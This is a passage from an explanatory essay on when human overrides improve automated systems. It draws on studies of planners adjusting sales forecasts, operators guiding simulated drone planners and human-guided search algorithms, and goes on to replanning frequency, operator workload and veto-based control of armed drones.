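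The update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain was small and could have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the newer finding as exploratory because they tested many characteristics separately without correcting for the number of tests. Still, it suggests giving people decisions that the machine doesn't make, as an alternative to improving how they overrule it.

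### Staff who adjust computer forecasts

Businesses have collected far more evidence on overruling machines than robotics laboratories have, because many of them let staff change the output of forecasting software. The software predicts next month's sales of each product from past sales. Planners then review the forecasts and raise or lower some of them. The business uses the rest unchanged, so the arrangement resembles supervised autonomy more closely than most AI experiments do, although planners have days to decide and a robot's supervisor may have only seconds.

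Forecasting also avoids the problem of the missing counterfactual. The company has both the software's original forecast and the planners' version, so when the actual sales come in a month later, it can work out how wrong the original would have been. The comparison is fair unless the forecast itself affects sales, as a low forecast can if it leaves the shelves empty.

#### Forecast value added

Companies call the resulting measure forecast value added. *FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) defines it as the change in a forecasting performance metric that can be attributed to one step or participant in the process. The usual metric is the average percentage error, and the first step is a naive forecast, which assumes that next month's sales will equal this month's.

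In his example, the naive forecast is off by 50% on average, the software's by 40% and the final forecast, after managers have changed it, by 42%. The software cuts the error by 10 points, and the managers' changes add 2 back. A company that compared only the naive and final forecasts would see an 8-point improvement and might credit its managers with part of it.

Gilliland reports a real case of this pattern at Newell Rubbermaid, a maker of household goods, where the software improved on the naive forecast by 5 points and people's changes made the software's forecast 2 points worse. At the mattress company Tempur-Pedic, a manager stopped requiring sales staff to adjust every forecast and instead challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner", meaning the computer. The staff then made fewer frivolous changes. The old requirement had in effect set f close to 1, since staff had to alter good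 forecasts along with bad ones.

These cases come from talks at industry conferences, and Gilliland worked for SAS, which sells forecasting software, so they show what can happen more than what usually happens. He also warns that some differences across thousands of products will be due to chance.

#### Which adjustments helped

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), a much larger study, reports better results for the planners. It covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies, and in three of them the planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often made the forecast worse. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it, and planners who raised a forecast were more often wrong about the direction. The researchers attribute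 this to a general bias towards optimism.

An earlier working paper on the same companies, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), gives detailed figures, which may differ somewhat from those in the published article. Three of the companies made medicines, food and household products, and their planners changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts. The fourth was a retailer, whose planners changed 8% of forecasts in one group of products and 14% in another. The table shows the average and median percentage errors of the changed forecasts, before and after the change.

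| Adjustment | Average error, before → after | Median error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |

Lowering forecasts helped in both groups, on both measures. When the manufacturers' planners raised forecasts, the median error fell but the average error rose, because a minority of very bad changes outweighed many modest improvements. Whether those planners added value depends on how much the large errors cost the company, as in the weighted version of the rule.

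The retailer's planners did worst when they raised forecasts. The software's forecasts for those products had a median signed error of zero, so on the whole they needed no correction, and the planners' changes left them far too high. The planners raised only about 5% of all forecasts, so f was low, but they chose those forecasts badly and spoiled many of them, so h ÷ f was low and d was high. They may not have been trying only to predict sales, though. Fildes and colleagues found that the retailer often confused the forecast with the decision about how much to stock, and someone who fears empty shelves may have good reason to order more than they expect to sell.

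The size of an adjustment matters partly because it reflects how sure the planners were. Fildes and colleagues assume that people make a large change only when they have information they consider reliable, and hedge with a small one when they don't. Among the manufacturers, 74% of the larger increases were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. At the retailer, the figures were 61% and 36%, so the smaller increases did worse than chance. Decreases were in the right direction more often, ranging from 63% for the manufacturers' smaller ones to 82% for the retailer's larger ones.

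The working paper tested a ban on small adjustments by cancelling the smaller half of the adjustments in a set of later forecasts, which brought no reliable improvement. Removing the small increases made little difference because they had done little damage. The small decreases were usually in the right direction but didn't go far enough, and cancelling them raised the manufacturers' average error from 29.8% to 36.0%.

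Halving every upward adjustment cut the average error from 42.5% to 38.1% for the manufacturers and from 47.7% to 38.5% for the retailer, but halving downward adjustments increased the error. A rule that restrains all overruling can therefore block useful interventions along with harmful ones, so a company would first need to know which kind its staff tend to make.

Planners can also be good at choosing which forecasts to change. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes studies by Mathews and Diamantopoulos at a British healthcare company, where managers were good at picking out the inaccurate forecasts. Their changes improved accuracy overall, even though they too were over-optimistic. Their h ÷ f was high, but they were poor at judging how large the correction should be.

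### Information the machine lacks

Overruling a good machine requires strong evidence that the decision at hand is wrong. For the supervisor in the example, an intervention helps on average only if the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds d ÷ (c + d), or about 42%. If the machine is right 95% of the time, that chance starts at 5%, so something about the case has to raise it above the 42% threshold.

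The ratio h ÷ f measures how strongly the supervisor's decision to step in points to an error by the machine. A ratio of 6, as in the example, raises the chance of an error from 5% to 24%, which is still too low to break even. Breaking even requires a ratio of about 14 if the machine is 95% accurate, and about 71 if it is 99% accurate. A second look at the same data will rarely provide evidence that strong, but new information can, such as a phone call reporting that the tunnel ahead has flooded.

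This is why a supervisor with private information (relevant facts the machine doesn't have) can add value even when the machine is far more accurate than they are. Suppose a supervisor steps in only when they have such information, catching just 20% of errors but disturbing only 0.5% of correct decisions, with c and d as before. When the machine is 95% accurate, this supervisor adds about half a point, whereas the busier supervisor lost 2.65 points. They continue to add value until the machine is right about 98% of the time.

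Research on forecasting suggests that such information matters. The laboratory studies reviewed by Fildes and colleagues suggest that people adjust forecasts even when they know nothing extra, partly because they see patterns in random variation, and that this reduces accuracy. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, people kept adjusting while a display showed them that the changes were costing them money. Adjustments were likely to help when people knew of an event that the software had not taken into account, such as a coming sales promotion, if the information was reliable and random variation did not swamp the effect.

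*Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Systematic Events* (2019) attributes most of the value of human input to contextual information and close knowledge of the product. The advantage shrinks if the machine gets the same information. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) describes a study in which human adjustments for promotions helped especially when the statistical model did not include promotions.

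The person must have the information and also give it the right weight. Fildes and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined the software's forecast with the planners' adjustment and tested it on later data. For the forecasts that the retailer's planners had raised, the average error was 30.3% with the software alone, 47.7% after the planners' changes, and 27.4% with the model. The planners may well have known something useful but greatly exaggerated its effect, although the model's lower error could also have come from correcting faults in the software's forecast.

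Radiologists have made the opposite mistake. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found that giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments. When the AI and the doctor have looked at the same scan, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Planners run a similar risk when they raise a forecast to reflect strong recent sales that the software has already counted.

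Some people use extra information well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in the courts, describes a study of 62 judges in which a subset outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. The review takes this as suggestive evidence that these judges were better at picking out what was relevant in the additional information they had. Most of the evidence in that field is less encouraging. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) notes that people often misjudge when to override an algorithm, even if they have information it lacks. Overrides can also reflect prejudice. The same paper cites a risk-assessment tool in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override a low-risk score if the defendant was Black.

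A company can help by asking planners to record the fact behind each override. Fildes and colleagues recommend that planners choose a reason from a standard list whenever they change a forecast, which should discourage changes made on a hunch and let the company check later which reasons were good. Three of the four companies already had a notes feature in their software, but planners used it too inconsistently to be able to explain their past adjustments from it. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes having a software agent revise the forecasts, with limits on the changes it can make and a requirement to support each one with evidence. If such an agent can find out about a promotion or a flooded tunnel by itself, its supervisor will need to know something else to justify overruling it.

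## An experiment that compared a guided planner with an unguided one

A supervisor with the same information as the machine can still improve its decisions if the machine plans only a short way ahead. Cummings and colleagues tested such a case in their 2012 experiment with the drone simulator described earlier. Operators who guided the planner found up to 50% more targets than the planner did without guidance. The 50% figure is the largest of several differences, and it comes from nine selected people working with a planner from about 2010.

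### How the planner and the operator divided the work

Each operator supervised a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The mission was to find moving targets, track those that were hostile or unidentified, and destroy the hostile ones. The operators and the vehicles had a map of the terrain but no information about how many targets there were or where they would go. The mission was easier to plan than a real one because the targets followed predetermined paths instead of fleeing, and nothing could destroy a vehicle. The experiment therefore did not test how operators would handle the sudden loss of a vehicle.

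The vehicles divided most tasks among themselves in an auction. Each vehicle ran its own copy of the planning software, which chose the tasks that would add most to its plan's score. The vehicle's bid for each task was the amount the task would add. For instance, if following a target would raise a drone's score from 20 to 26, the drone bid 6. If the boat bid 9 for the same target, the boat got the task. Neighbouring vehicles compared bids, the losers chose other tasks, and the bidding continued until no two vehicles claimed the same task.

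This procedure is called the consensus-based bundle algorithm because each vehicle bids for a bundle of tasks instead of only its next one. The vehicles needed to know one another's bids but not one another's positions. They could swap tasks without waiting for the operator and carry out their plans even if they lost contact with the ground.

Searching worked differently. Unless the operator asked for a search of a particular place, a vehicle looked for new targets only when it had time to spare before its next task. To guide this search, the planner kept a map divided into cells, each with an estimated probability of containing an undiscovered target. When a vehicle observed part of a cell, the planner lowered the estimate:

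new probability = old probability × (1 − share of the cell observed)

If a cell's chance of containing a target was 40%, it dropped to 10% after a vehicle had observed three-quarters of the cell. Over time, the planner also shifted some of each cell's probability to its neighbours, since an undiscovered target could have moved there. If a known target went unobserved for too long, the planner treated it as lost and the vehicles had to search for it again.

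A vehicle with spare time took the route most likely to reveal new targets. It recalculated this route every second, so it could look only four waypoints ahead. If a vehicle can move to any of eight neighbouring cells at each step, there are 4,096 possible routes of four steps but almost 17 million of eight.

To make up for this limit, an operator could add a search task and give it a priority and a time window. The task then entered the auction alongside the others. On a separate screen, the operator could compare the current schedule with the planner's proposal before editing or approving it.

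### The sessions and the baseline

Participants spent about 30 minutes on a tutorial and practice, then ran three 10-minute sessions. A green button and a sound signaled when an improved plan was ready for review. These prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Each session used one interval, and the order varied between participants. The planner could produce a new plan about every 10 seconds, but the researchers held the plans back until the next prompt. They wanted to control the interval because earlier research had found that frequent requests to review plans can overload operators.

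The analysis included nine of the 31 participants. These nine changed about 30% of the planner's proposals, played video games more than the average participant, and had no military experience.

In the unguided baseline, the obedient operator described earlier ran 27 sessions, nine at each interval, and never added a search task. The guided condition also had 27 sessions, so each condition covered four and a half hours of simulated missions.

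### Results by task

The p-values in the table give the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if guidance had no effect.

| Measure | Guided compared with unguided | p-value for guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more, but no clear difference with prompts every 120 seconds | Below 0.001 |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more | Below 0.001 |
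| Share of time targets stayed tracked | No measurable gain | Not reported |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No difference | 0.974 |

Guided teams searched less area and found fewer targets with prompts every 30 seconds than with prompts every 120 seconds. Their results at 45 and 120 seconds were about the same. The operators were busy for 44% of the session on average, not counting time spent watching. Earlier research had found that performance can drop sharply when this share exceeds 70%, so these operators had time to spare. The experiment doesn't show how much guidance would help overloaded operators.

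Cummings and colleagues attribute the gain in search to people's ability to scan a scene and notice where to look. They also infer that operators were better at judging when to return to an area. Since the targets kept moving, an area that was empty five minutes earlier could be worth another visit. At 120 seconds, guided and unguided teams covered about the same area, but the guided teams found over 20% more targets, so they must have searched in better places or at better times.

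Tracking requires repeatedly calculating where each target is likely to be, which vehicle can reach it and when to look again. A person can't do this quickly for several targets at once. Operators could also do little to improve how a target was engaged, because once they had labelled it hostile, the armed drone followed it until the order to fire arrived.

However, the type of calculation may not be the only reason for these differences. The planner alone kept targets tracked between 79% and 99% of the time, so at the top of that range there was almost nothing to improve. Operators also had fewer ways to help, because they could send vehicles to look for a lost target but could not directly control how a vehicle followed one. Testing whether people are poor at assisting with tracking would require a harder tracking problem and an interface that let operators influence the tracking.

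### Problems with the comparison

The nine operators were the best-performing group, and the researchers identified them only after the experiment. Selecting operators this way can itself produce an apparent gain. If 31 operators add nothing on average and a researcher keeps only the nine with the highest scores, those nine will be roughly one standard deviation above the average, partly through luck. The researchers selected people who reviewed plans when prompted, not directly by score, so the bias is probably smaller. But those people also tended to score higher, and their scores were part of the reason for analysing only this group. Selecting cooperative operators in a practice round, before the scored sessions, would have avoided much of the problem, though it would not have shown how much the other 22 participants helped or harmed performance.

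Using one person for the baseline matters less, because an obedient operator makes few decisions. The purpose of the baseline is to show how much the planner's own results varied, and the 27 sessions do that. However, this person got more practice at the remaining human tasks than participants who ran only three sessions. Any resulting advantage would make the baseline too strong, so the comparison would understate the value of guidance.

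#### How often the planner asked for approval

The unguided planner searched more area when prompts were less frequent. Cummings and colleagues think this happened because vehicles searched when they had no other tasks, and a longer wait for approval delayed new tracking and engagement tasks. With prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, those tasks arrived sooner and left less time for searching. Operators may therefore have been partly compensating for the researchers' choice of interval when prompts were more frequent. A designer who mainly wanted to search more area could have kept the unguided planner and prompted less often.

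A fairer comparison would give each system the interval that suits it best. Guidance would then have no clear advantage in area searched, because the unguided planner did as well at 120 seconds. The researchers also saw no sign that the unguided planner had reached its limit, so it might have searched more area at longer intervals. This argument is weaker for targets found, because the guided teams found more at all three intervals.

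It is uncertain whether even the gap in area really closed. A direct test found no reliable change in the benefit of guidance with the interval (p = 0.501). The difference was statistically clear at 30 and 45 seconds but not at 120, which could easily happen with so few operators even if the benefit did not change. The experiment is too small to show how much of the gain came from the timing of the prompts.

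Operators may also have helped simply by turning search from a spare-time activity into a scheduled task. Software could do the same, for example by creating a search task wherever no vehicle had looked for several minutes. The experiment had no such automated baseline, and it did not separate the effects of adding search tasks and editing schedules, so it can't show which intervention led to the extra targets being found.

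*Decentralized planning for autonomous agents cooperating in complex missions*, a 2010 thesis by Whitten, one of the experiment's co-authors, compared the short-range search with a version that used more information to plan further ahead. He tested both with and without a simulated operator, and the longer-range version found more targets. Some of the advantage of human guidance therefore probably depended on a weakness in the software that engineers could reduce. Because the operator was simulated, the tests can't show how much real people would still have added to the better planner.

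#### What counted as success

The paper describes engaging hostile targets as a collaborative task, even though guidance did not improve the score. "Collaborative" here means that the person made the grave decision to fire while the planner kept the armed drone in position. This division of responsibility is sensible, but it isn't evidence that interventions added value, because launch approval was a required input in the baseline too.

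It is also puzzling that guided teams found many more targets but did not destroy more hostile ones, since the authors describe destroying targets as the ultimate goal of the search. The authors do not explain this. Perhaps the extra targets were mostly friendly or unidentified, or the teams found the hostile ones too late in a 10-minute session to act on them. Guidance had no measurable benefit if the only purpose of finding targets was to destroy hostile ones, but it helped a good deal if knowing where friendly and unidentified targets were also mattered.

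The best-supported result is that cooperative operators helped this planner find more moving targets without a measurable loss in tracking or engagement. The experiment doesn't establish that an average operator would do the same, or that the benefit would usually be close to 50%. The result also depends on how willing operators are to disagree with the planner. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, found that frequent video-game players tended to trust the planner too much. Gamers encouraged to trust it less at the start performed 10% better than those encouraged to trust it more. The nine operators in the 2012 analysis were also keen gamers, so they may have accepted some plans they should have changed.

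### Human guidance compared with more computing time

Designers can often let an algorithm run for longer instead of asking a person for help. *Human-Guided Tabu Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2002) measured how much longer an unguided algorithm had to run to match one guided by a person. Tabu search improves a solution through many small changes. At each step, it makes the best change available, even if that change makes the solution worse, and temporarily avoids undoing it. This helps it escape from solutions that no single change can improve.

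Users could edit the solution by hand, return to an earlier version, or stop and restart the search. They could also specify which parts the algorithm could move freely and which it had to leave alone. In a list of seven items, for example, fixing one item and restricting two others reduced the possible orders from 5,040 to 12. This let the algorithm focus its search on the part the user thought worth changing.

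Seven students trained for two to four hours and then spent 10 minutes on each problem. In the delivery problem, they chose which of 300 customers a truck with a limited range should visit to deliver as many packages as possible. In the diagram problem, they rearranged a network so that fewer lines crossed. On average, the unguided algorithm needed 61 minutes to match 10 minutes of guided search on deliveries, and 79 minutes on diagrams. The averages don't show how often the unguided algorithm caught up much sooner, so the table compares the results for 20 trials of each problem.

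| Unguided running time | Deliveries: guided result better / worse | Diagrams: guided result better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16 / 4 | 14 / 3 / 3 |
| 60 minutes | 8 / 12 | 10 / 8 / 2 |
| 150 minutes | 4 / 16 | 9 / 9 / 2 |

The gain looks smaller when measured by solution quality. With 10 minutes each, the guided diagrams averaged about 1.5 fewer crossings than the unguided ones. For comparison, the unguided algorithm left about 38 crossings after five minutes, and the best possible solutions averaged about 33. After 150 minutes, the unguided diagrams had about two fewer crossings than the guided ones, because guidance lost by larger margins than it won by. Saving an hour of computing is valuable if someone needs an answer in 10 minutes, as a drone operator might, but much less valuable if the computer can run overnight.

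The experiment ran on a 1,000 MHz PC. A faster computer would speed up the algorithm with or without guidance, but people would still need time to look at a solution and decide what to try, so faster hardware probably favours the unguided search. Better software might too, since standard programs for laying out such diagrams did slightly better than five minutes of unguided tabu search.

Users helped most when they saw a combination of changes that would improve the solution only if made together. In the delivery problem, they might remove a whole cluster of distant customers from the route and search again. The algorithm was good at small steps but tended to miss this larger one because removing just one or two customers barely shortened the trip. Drone operators similarly helped with a larger step when they sent a vehicle beyond the planner's four-waypoint limit.

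Klau and colleagues also tested whether people could improve solutions that the algorithm had already worked on for five hours. The testers were experienced users and included some of the researchers. For delivery and factory scheduling, half an hour of guidance produced slightly larger improvements than 10 more hours of unguided search. For the diagrams, guidance reduced the average number of crossings from 253.13 to 251.13, while 10 more unguided hours reduced it to 250.75. Users matched or beat the unguided search on most diagrams, but one large loss made their average worse. There were only eight diagram trials, so a few more could easily change that result.

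The researchers chose students from selective universities and aimed to show that some people could guide the search, not that most could. The analysis of the nine drone operators had the same kind of limit, but here the researchers planned it from the start.

#### Where people could see what to change

*Human-Guided Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2003), a later survey of the same project, covers more types of problem. In a vehicle-routing test, 90 minutes of computation followed by 90 minutes of human guidance produced schedules that needed 11.88 vehicles on average. After 20 hours without guidance, the same algorithm produced schedules that needed 12.06, and the best known solutions needed 11.5. Guidance made a weak algorithm competitive with good ones, though the absolute gain was again small.

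People were especially useful in packing rectangles into as little height as possible. After two hours, the unguided program's layouts were on average between 3.3% and 4.3% taller than the optimum. Users then had to find layouts one percentage point closer to the optimum, and did so in all 15 cases, taking about 15 minutes on average. They could see which areas were tightly packed, leave those alone and direct the program to the gaps. The comparison wasn't equal, because the users had a target to beat and the program did not.

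Protein folding produced the opposite result. Users had to arrange a chain of amino acids on a grid and struggled to guide the program, perhaps because the geometry was unintuitive. But the unguided program found new best solutions for the three longest test problems in the literature. It used a new kind of move that the researchers had invented while making the chain easier to rearrange by hand, so human insight helped most when the researchers built it into the algorithm.

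### Guidance with later systems

Later comparisons use different tasks, so they can't show how much an operator would add to a current drone planner. Some use Bayesian optimisation, which estimates how a result depends on settings and uses that estimate to choose which settings to try next. In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (2020), people who guided such an algorithm scored significantly higher than the algorithm did alone, and their advantage grew as the trial progressed. Participants who already understood Bayesian optimisation did not score higher overall, though they may have needed fewer steps to reach a similar result.

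The participants often gave the algorithm values far from the true ones to steer its search. This complicates the distinction between an intervention and a required input. The algorithm needs a value to continue, but a person who deliberately exaggerates that value is also trying to change the algorithm's course. A baseline would therefore need to replace the exaggerated values with accurate ones rather than simply remove the person's input.

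In *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024), chemical engineering students guided the design of a reactor and a biological production process over 32 rounds. As a baseline, the researchers also ran the algorithm 32 times on each problem without human input. Because no operator had to follow the algorithm's instructions, the baseline did not depend on anyone's reaction time or practice.

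The outdoor search missions described earlier, which used real robots, had a gain of about 11% over the autonomous baseline. The gain in the drone simulator was larger, at over 20%, but the real robots missed so little on their own that even a perfect supervisor could have added only 18.5%.

As software gets better at planning, people may spend less time pointing out neglected areas and more time correcting the goals. *SailSearch* (2026) describes an AI agent that developed optimisation methods with human guidance. Most of the person's corrections concerned objectives, standards of evidence and the use of computing time. For example, the person required test problems that were hard for both a commercial solver and a simpler search method, and the agent had to drop one way of generating problems when the solver solved an example within seconds. The person also asked whether a slow preparatory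 calculation was worth the time it took. The agent measured the time and developed a schedule that started with faster searches. These interventions changed what the agent was trying to achieve and how it judged its progress, so a fair comparison with an unguided run would have to specify the agent's starting goals and standards in advance.

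## What happens when operators overrule the planner too often

The nine operators who helped the drone planner find more targets reviewed its new plans when the green button lit up. Others using the same simulator often ignored the button and called up plans whenever they liked. In a 2010 study, Cummings and colleagues concluded that these operators increased their own workload and kept the vehicles from performing at full capacity. This is evidence that people can interfere too much, but the study grouped operators by when they reviewed plans, not by how often they overruled them.

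### Agreeing about when to replan

Operators were prompted at the same three intervals as in the 2012 comparison and could also open the planning screen between prompts. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a thesis by one of the researchers, reports that the experiment had 33 participants. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) reports that "consenters", the researchers' term for people who consistently responded to the prompts, performed significantly better and had a lower workload. At least a third of the operators ignored the prompted intervals.

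Operators with negative views of unmanned aircraft also tended to do worse, while people who played video games tended to work more closely with the planner and do better. Cummings, Clare and Hart published a two-page correction to the study, *Erratum* (2010), later that year, so anyone reusing the study's exact figures should check them against it.

In this research, a "consenter" is an operator who replans when prompted, whether or not they accept the proposed plan. Replanning means opening the screen that compares the current plan with the proposed one. An operator who does this every 20 seconds and accepts every proposal never overrules the planner, while one who waits for each prompt and then rewrites the schedule overrules it every time. The nine consenters in the 2012 comparison changed about 30% of the proposals, even though they looked at them when prompted.

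The 2010 study is therefore stronger evidence against needless reviews than against overrides. A review takes time even if the operator changes nothing, and during that time nobody is identifying targets or watching the map.

### Whether the disagreement caused the poor results

Frequent replanning may have lowered performance, or weaker operators may have replanned more. If replanning lowers performance, designers can limit it or train operators to do it less. If weaker operators replan more, limiting their replanning will not make them better operators, and an employer would do better to select different ones. Cummings and colleagues see implications for both selection and training.

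The comparison of consenters with everyone else can't establish cause and effect, because participants' own behaviour determined which group they were in. Gaming experience may have made people both more willing to follow the prompts and quicker at the task. Poor performance could also have led some operators to ignore the prompts, since an operator who keeps losing targets has good reason to look for a better plan. The same confounding makes helpful interventions look harmful in mission logs.

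The evidence about frequency is better because the researchers controlled how often the prompts came. Performance was worse when the prompts came more often, and differences in skill can't easily explain this because the same people worked at all three intervals.

In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) then let operators choose the interval between prompts. Twenty-nine people each ran three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They could turn a dial to set any interval from one second to six minutes, or to switch the prompts off. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions.

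| Starting interval | Operators who never changed it | Mean interval during the mission | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 65 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 70 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 102 seconds | 93 seconds |

The averages leave out ten missions in which the operator turned the prompts off at some point. Operators were free to change the interval between prompts but tended to stay near the one they were given, and missions that started with more frequent prompts had significantly worse results. How often people replan therefore depends partly on the designer's default.

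Operators were least willing to accept the longest interval. In the 2010 experiment, even the consenters replanned more often than the 120-second prompts required, so some apparent disagreement with the planner may just be impatience.

Neither experiment shows that reviews operators start themselves do harm. An operator who opens the planning screen unprompted may have noticed something on the map, while one who opens it because a sound played may have no other reason to look. Researchers could test for harm from unprompted reviews by locking the screen between prompts in a random half of missions. If the same operators did better with the screen locked, that would show their extra reviews hurt performance.

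### How busy an operator can be

Frequent replanning could lower performance by using up the operator's time. Researchers measure this with utilisation, the share of mission time the operator spends on tasks other than monitoring. In the drone simulator, those tasks were creating searches, identifying targets, approving weapon launches, answering messages and reviewing plans.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why trouble starts well before 100%. Suppose tasks arrive at random and vary in length, and one operator handles them in order. In the simplest model, the average wait before the operator starts a task is

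wait = average task length × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is utilisation. At 50%, a new task waits on average for as long as a task takes. At 90%, it waits nine times as long.

The next table applies this to replanning, with invented numbers. Each review takes 15 seconds, and the operator's other tasks fill 25% of the mission.

| Time between reviews | Time spent on reviews | Total utilisation | Average wait, in task lengths |
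|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 12.5% | 37.5% | 0.6 |
| 45 seconds | 33% | 58% | 1.4 |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 75% | 3 |
| 20 seconds | 75% | 100% | Grows without limit |

An operator who adds reviews on top of the prompts moves down this table. They may feel more in control, but newly found targets wait longer for someone to identify them. The model is crude, because real operators put urgent tasks first and reviews come at fairly regular times. It also leaves out the effect of switching between tasks. Clare and colleagues point out that operators have to concentrate on one task while staying ready for the next alert, and that dividing attention this way lowers performance further.

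#### The 70% figure

Hart writes that performance degrades significantly once operators are busy more than 70% of the time, and cites three earlier sources. In the queueing model, waits also grow as operators get busier, but there is no sudden change at 70%. The average wait is 2.3 task lengths at 70%, 3 at 75% and 4 at 80%. If performance does fall sharply, the reason must be something else, such as operators missing deadlines or losing track of the mission.

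The drone experiments provide little support for the exact number. Hart says that the designers of the 2010 mission aimed for a utilisation of about 70%, but the nine operators in the 2012 comparison averaged 44%. Her own experiment stayed far below the threshold.

The threshold should also vary with the task, because utilisation leaves out monitoring. An operator who is busy 70% of the time has 30% left for watching. That may be plenty if the vehicles rarely need attention, but far too little if the operator has to search live video for survivors. The threshold is useful as a warning that a mission plan that keeps its operator busy 85% of the time will probably go badly, but it doesn't show that 65% is safe.

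### Too little to do

Giving operators less to do can relieve overload, but they may then start to interfere because they are bored. The popular Yerkes–Dodson law, which dates from 1908, predicts that performance drops when people are either under-stimulated or over-stimulated. The law originally described arousal, and later researchers extended it to workload. Hart notes that researchers have reported steep drops in performance only at high workload, and she set out to test the effects of low workload.

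Her participants supervised the same kinds of drones for four hours. The vehicles moved at a tenth of their speed in the 2010 experiment, only four targets appeared, and prompts came every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants sat three to a room with food, magazines and internet access. To encourage effort, the study offered the best performer a $250 gift card. Thirty of the 39 participants produced complete data.

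The mission required operators to be busy for 1.87% of the time, about four and a half minutes, but they were busy for 11.4%, about 27 minutes. They spent the other 23 minutes on tasks they had set themselves, such as extra reviews, extra searches and second looks at targets they had already identified. Operators prompted every 10 minutes had more required work than those prompted every 30 minutes, but all three groups were busy for about the same total time. People seemed to add work until they reached a level they found bearable. Even so, they were distracted for 44% of the mission.

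Operators with higher utilisation found targets faster and destroyed hostile ones sooner, but their vehicles were worse at tracking targets already found. One likely reason is that every extra search gave the vehicles another task. Tracking was also the most automated part of the mission, so operators could do little to improve it and were more likely to disrupt it.

These comparisons are again between people who chose how active to be. An attentive person may do more and find more targets, and in Hart's data, busier operators also paid more attention. The experiment therefore can't show that making a bored operator do more would improve the search. Utilisation also explained only about a quarter of the variation in how well people found targets.

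Gaming experience was associated with good performance in the 2010 study, but with worse performance at destroying hostile targets in the four-hour missions. People who do well in a busy ten-minute session may not be the best choice for a long, quiet shift. The difference also makes it harder to attribute the 2010 results to operators who are weak in every setting.

### Advice that led people to interfere more

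An earlier simulator study gives a clearer example of people spoiling a workable plan. In Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, twelve participants each supervised four drones that had to destroy targets within fixed time windows. The drones already had routes and schedules, and the operator dealt with unexpected events. Participants worked with one of four levels of automated support:

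- Manual support listed the schedule as text, and the operator armed and fired the weapons.
- Passive support showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline.
- Active support added warnings about busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them.
- Super-active support showed the timeline, and the drones armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed the action.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that operators performed worst with the active level, although it should have helped them prevent overload. The display showed predicted problems across the whole schedule, and operators became overwhelmed trying to perfect the plans of all four drones at once instead of dealing with the next few minutes.

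The suggestions made this worse because each one addressed only one conflict. An operator could request a later arrival time for one drone and clear a busy period, but create another later. Requests could also fail. Approval was almost certain 15 minutes ahead and impossible just before the deadline. The display did not show these odds, and operators tended to treat all requests as equally likely to succeed.

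Passive support had the same timeline without the warnings and suggestions, so the advice is the likely cause. But there were only twelve participants, and each had two sessions, so none of them can have tried all four levels. Differences between participants could therefore account for some of the differences between displays.

### Acting unless someone objects

At the super-active level, a form of management by exception, the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each arming or firing action. This level did best on several measures, but it also had more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. Cummings and Mitchell found signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's decision without checking it properly.

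Management by exception saves time because the machine doesn't wait for approval, not because operators intervene better. It saves this time even if the operator never vetoes anything, but it also allows shots that nobody has reviewed, which management by consent would have stopped.

Suppose drones propose 500 shots, five of them at friendly targets. The supervisor is too busy to respond to one in five proposals of each kind, and judges the rest correctly. Under management by consent, the drones don't fire 99 justified shots, and they hit no friendly targets. Under management by exception, they fire all 495 justified shots and destroy one friendly target. Management by exception is better only if destroying a friendly target is less than 99 times as bad as missing a justified shot. A score that counts destroyed targets and subtracts a modest penalty for mistakes would easily favour management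 by exception.

This trade-off affects how many vehicles one person can supervise. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a study with experienced operators, concludes that one person can monitor the health and status of up to 15 drones but control the missions of no more than three. Earlier studies it reviews put the limit at four or five drones when the operator had to approve actions (management by consent). The limit rose substantially only when the drones could act unless the operator vetoed them (management by exception). A claim that one person can run a dozen armed drones may therefore depend on letting them fire without approval.

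Removing approvals doesn't remove every delay. Mitchell and colleagues found that drones spent most of their waiting time idle because operators hadn't realised that something needed their attention. They expect this to set a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise.

### Trust and conflicting priorities

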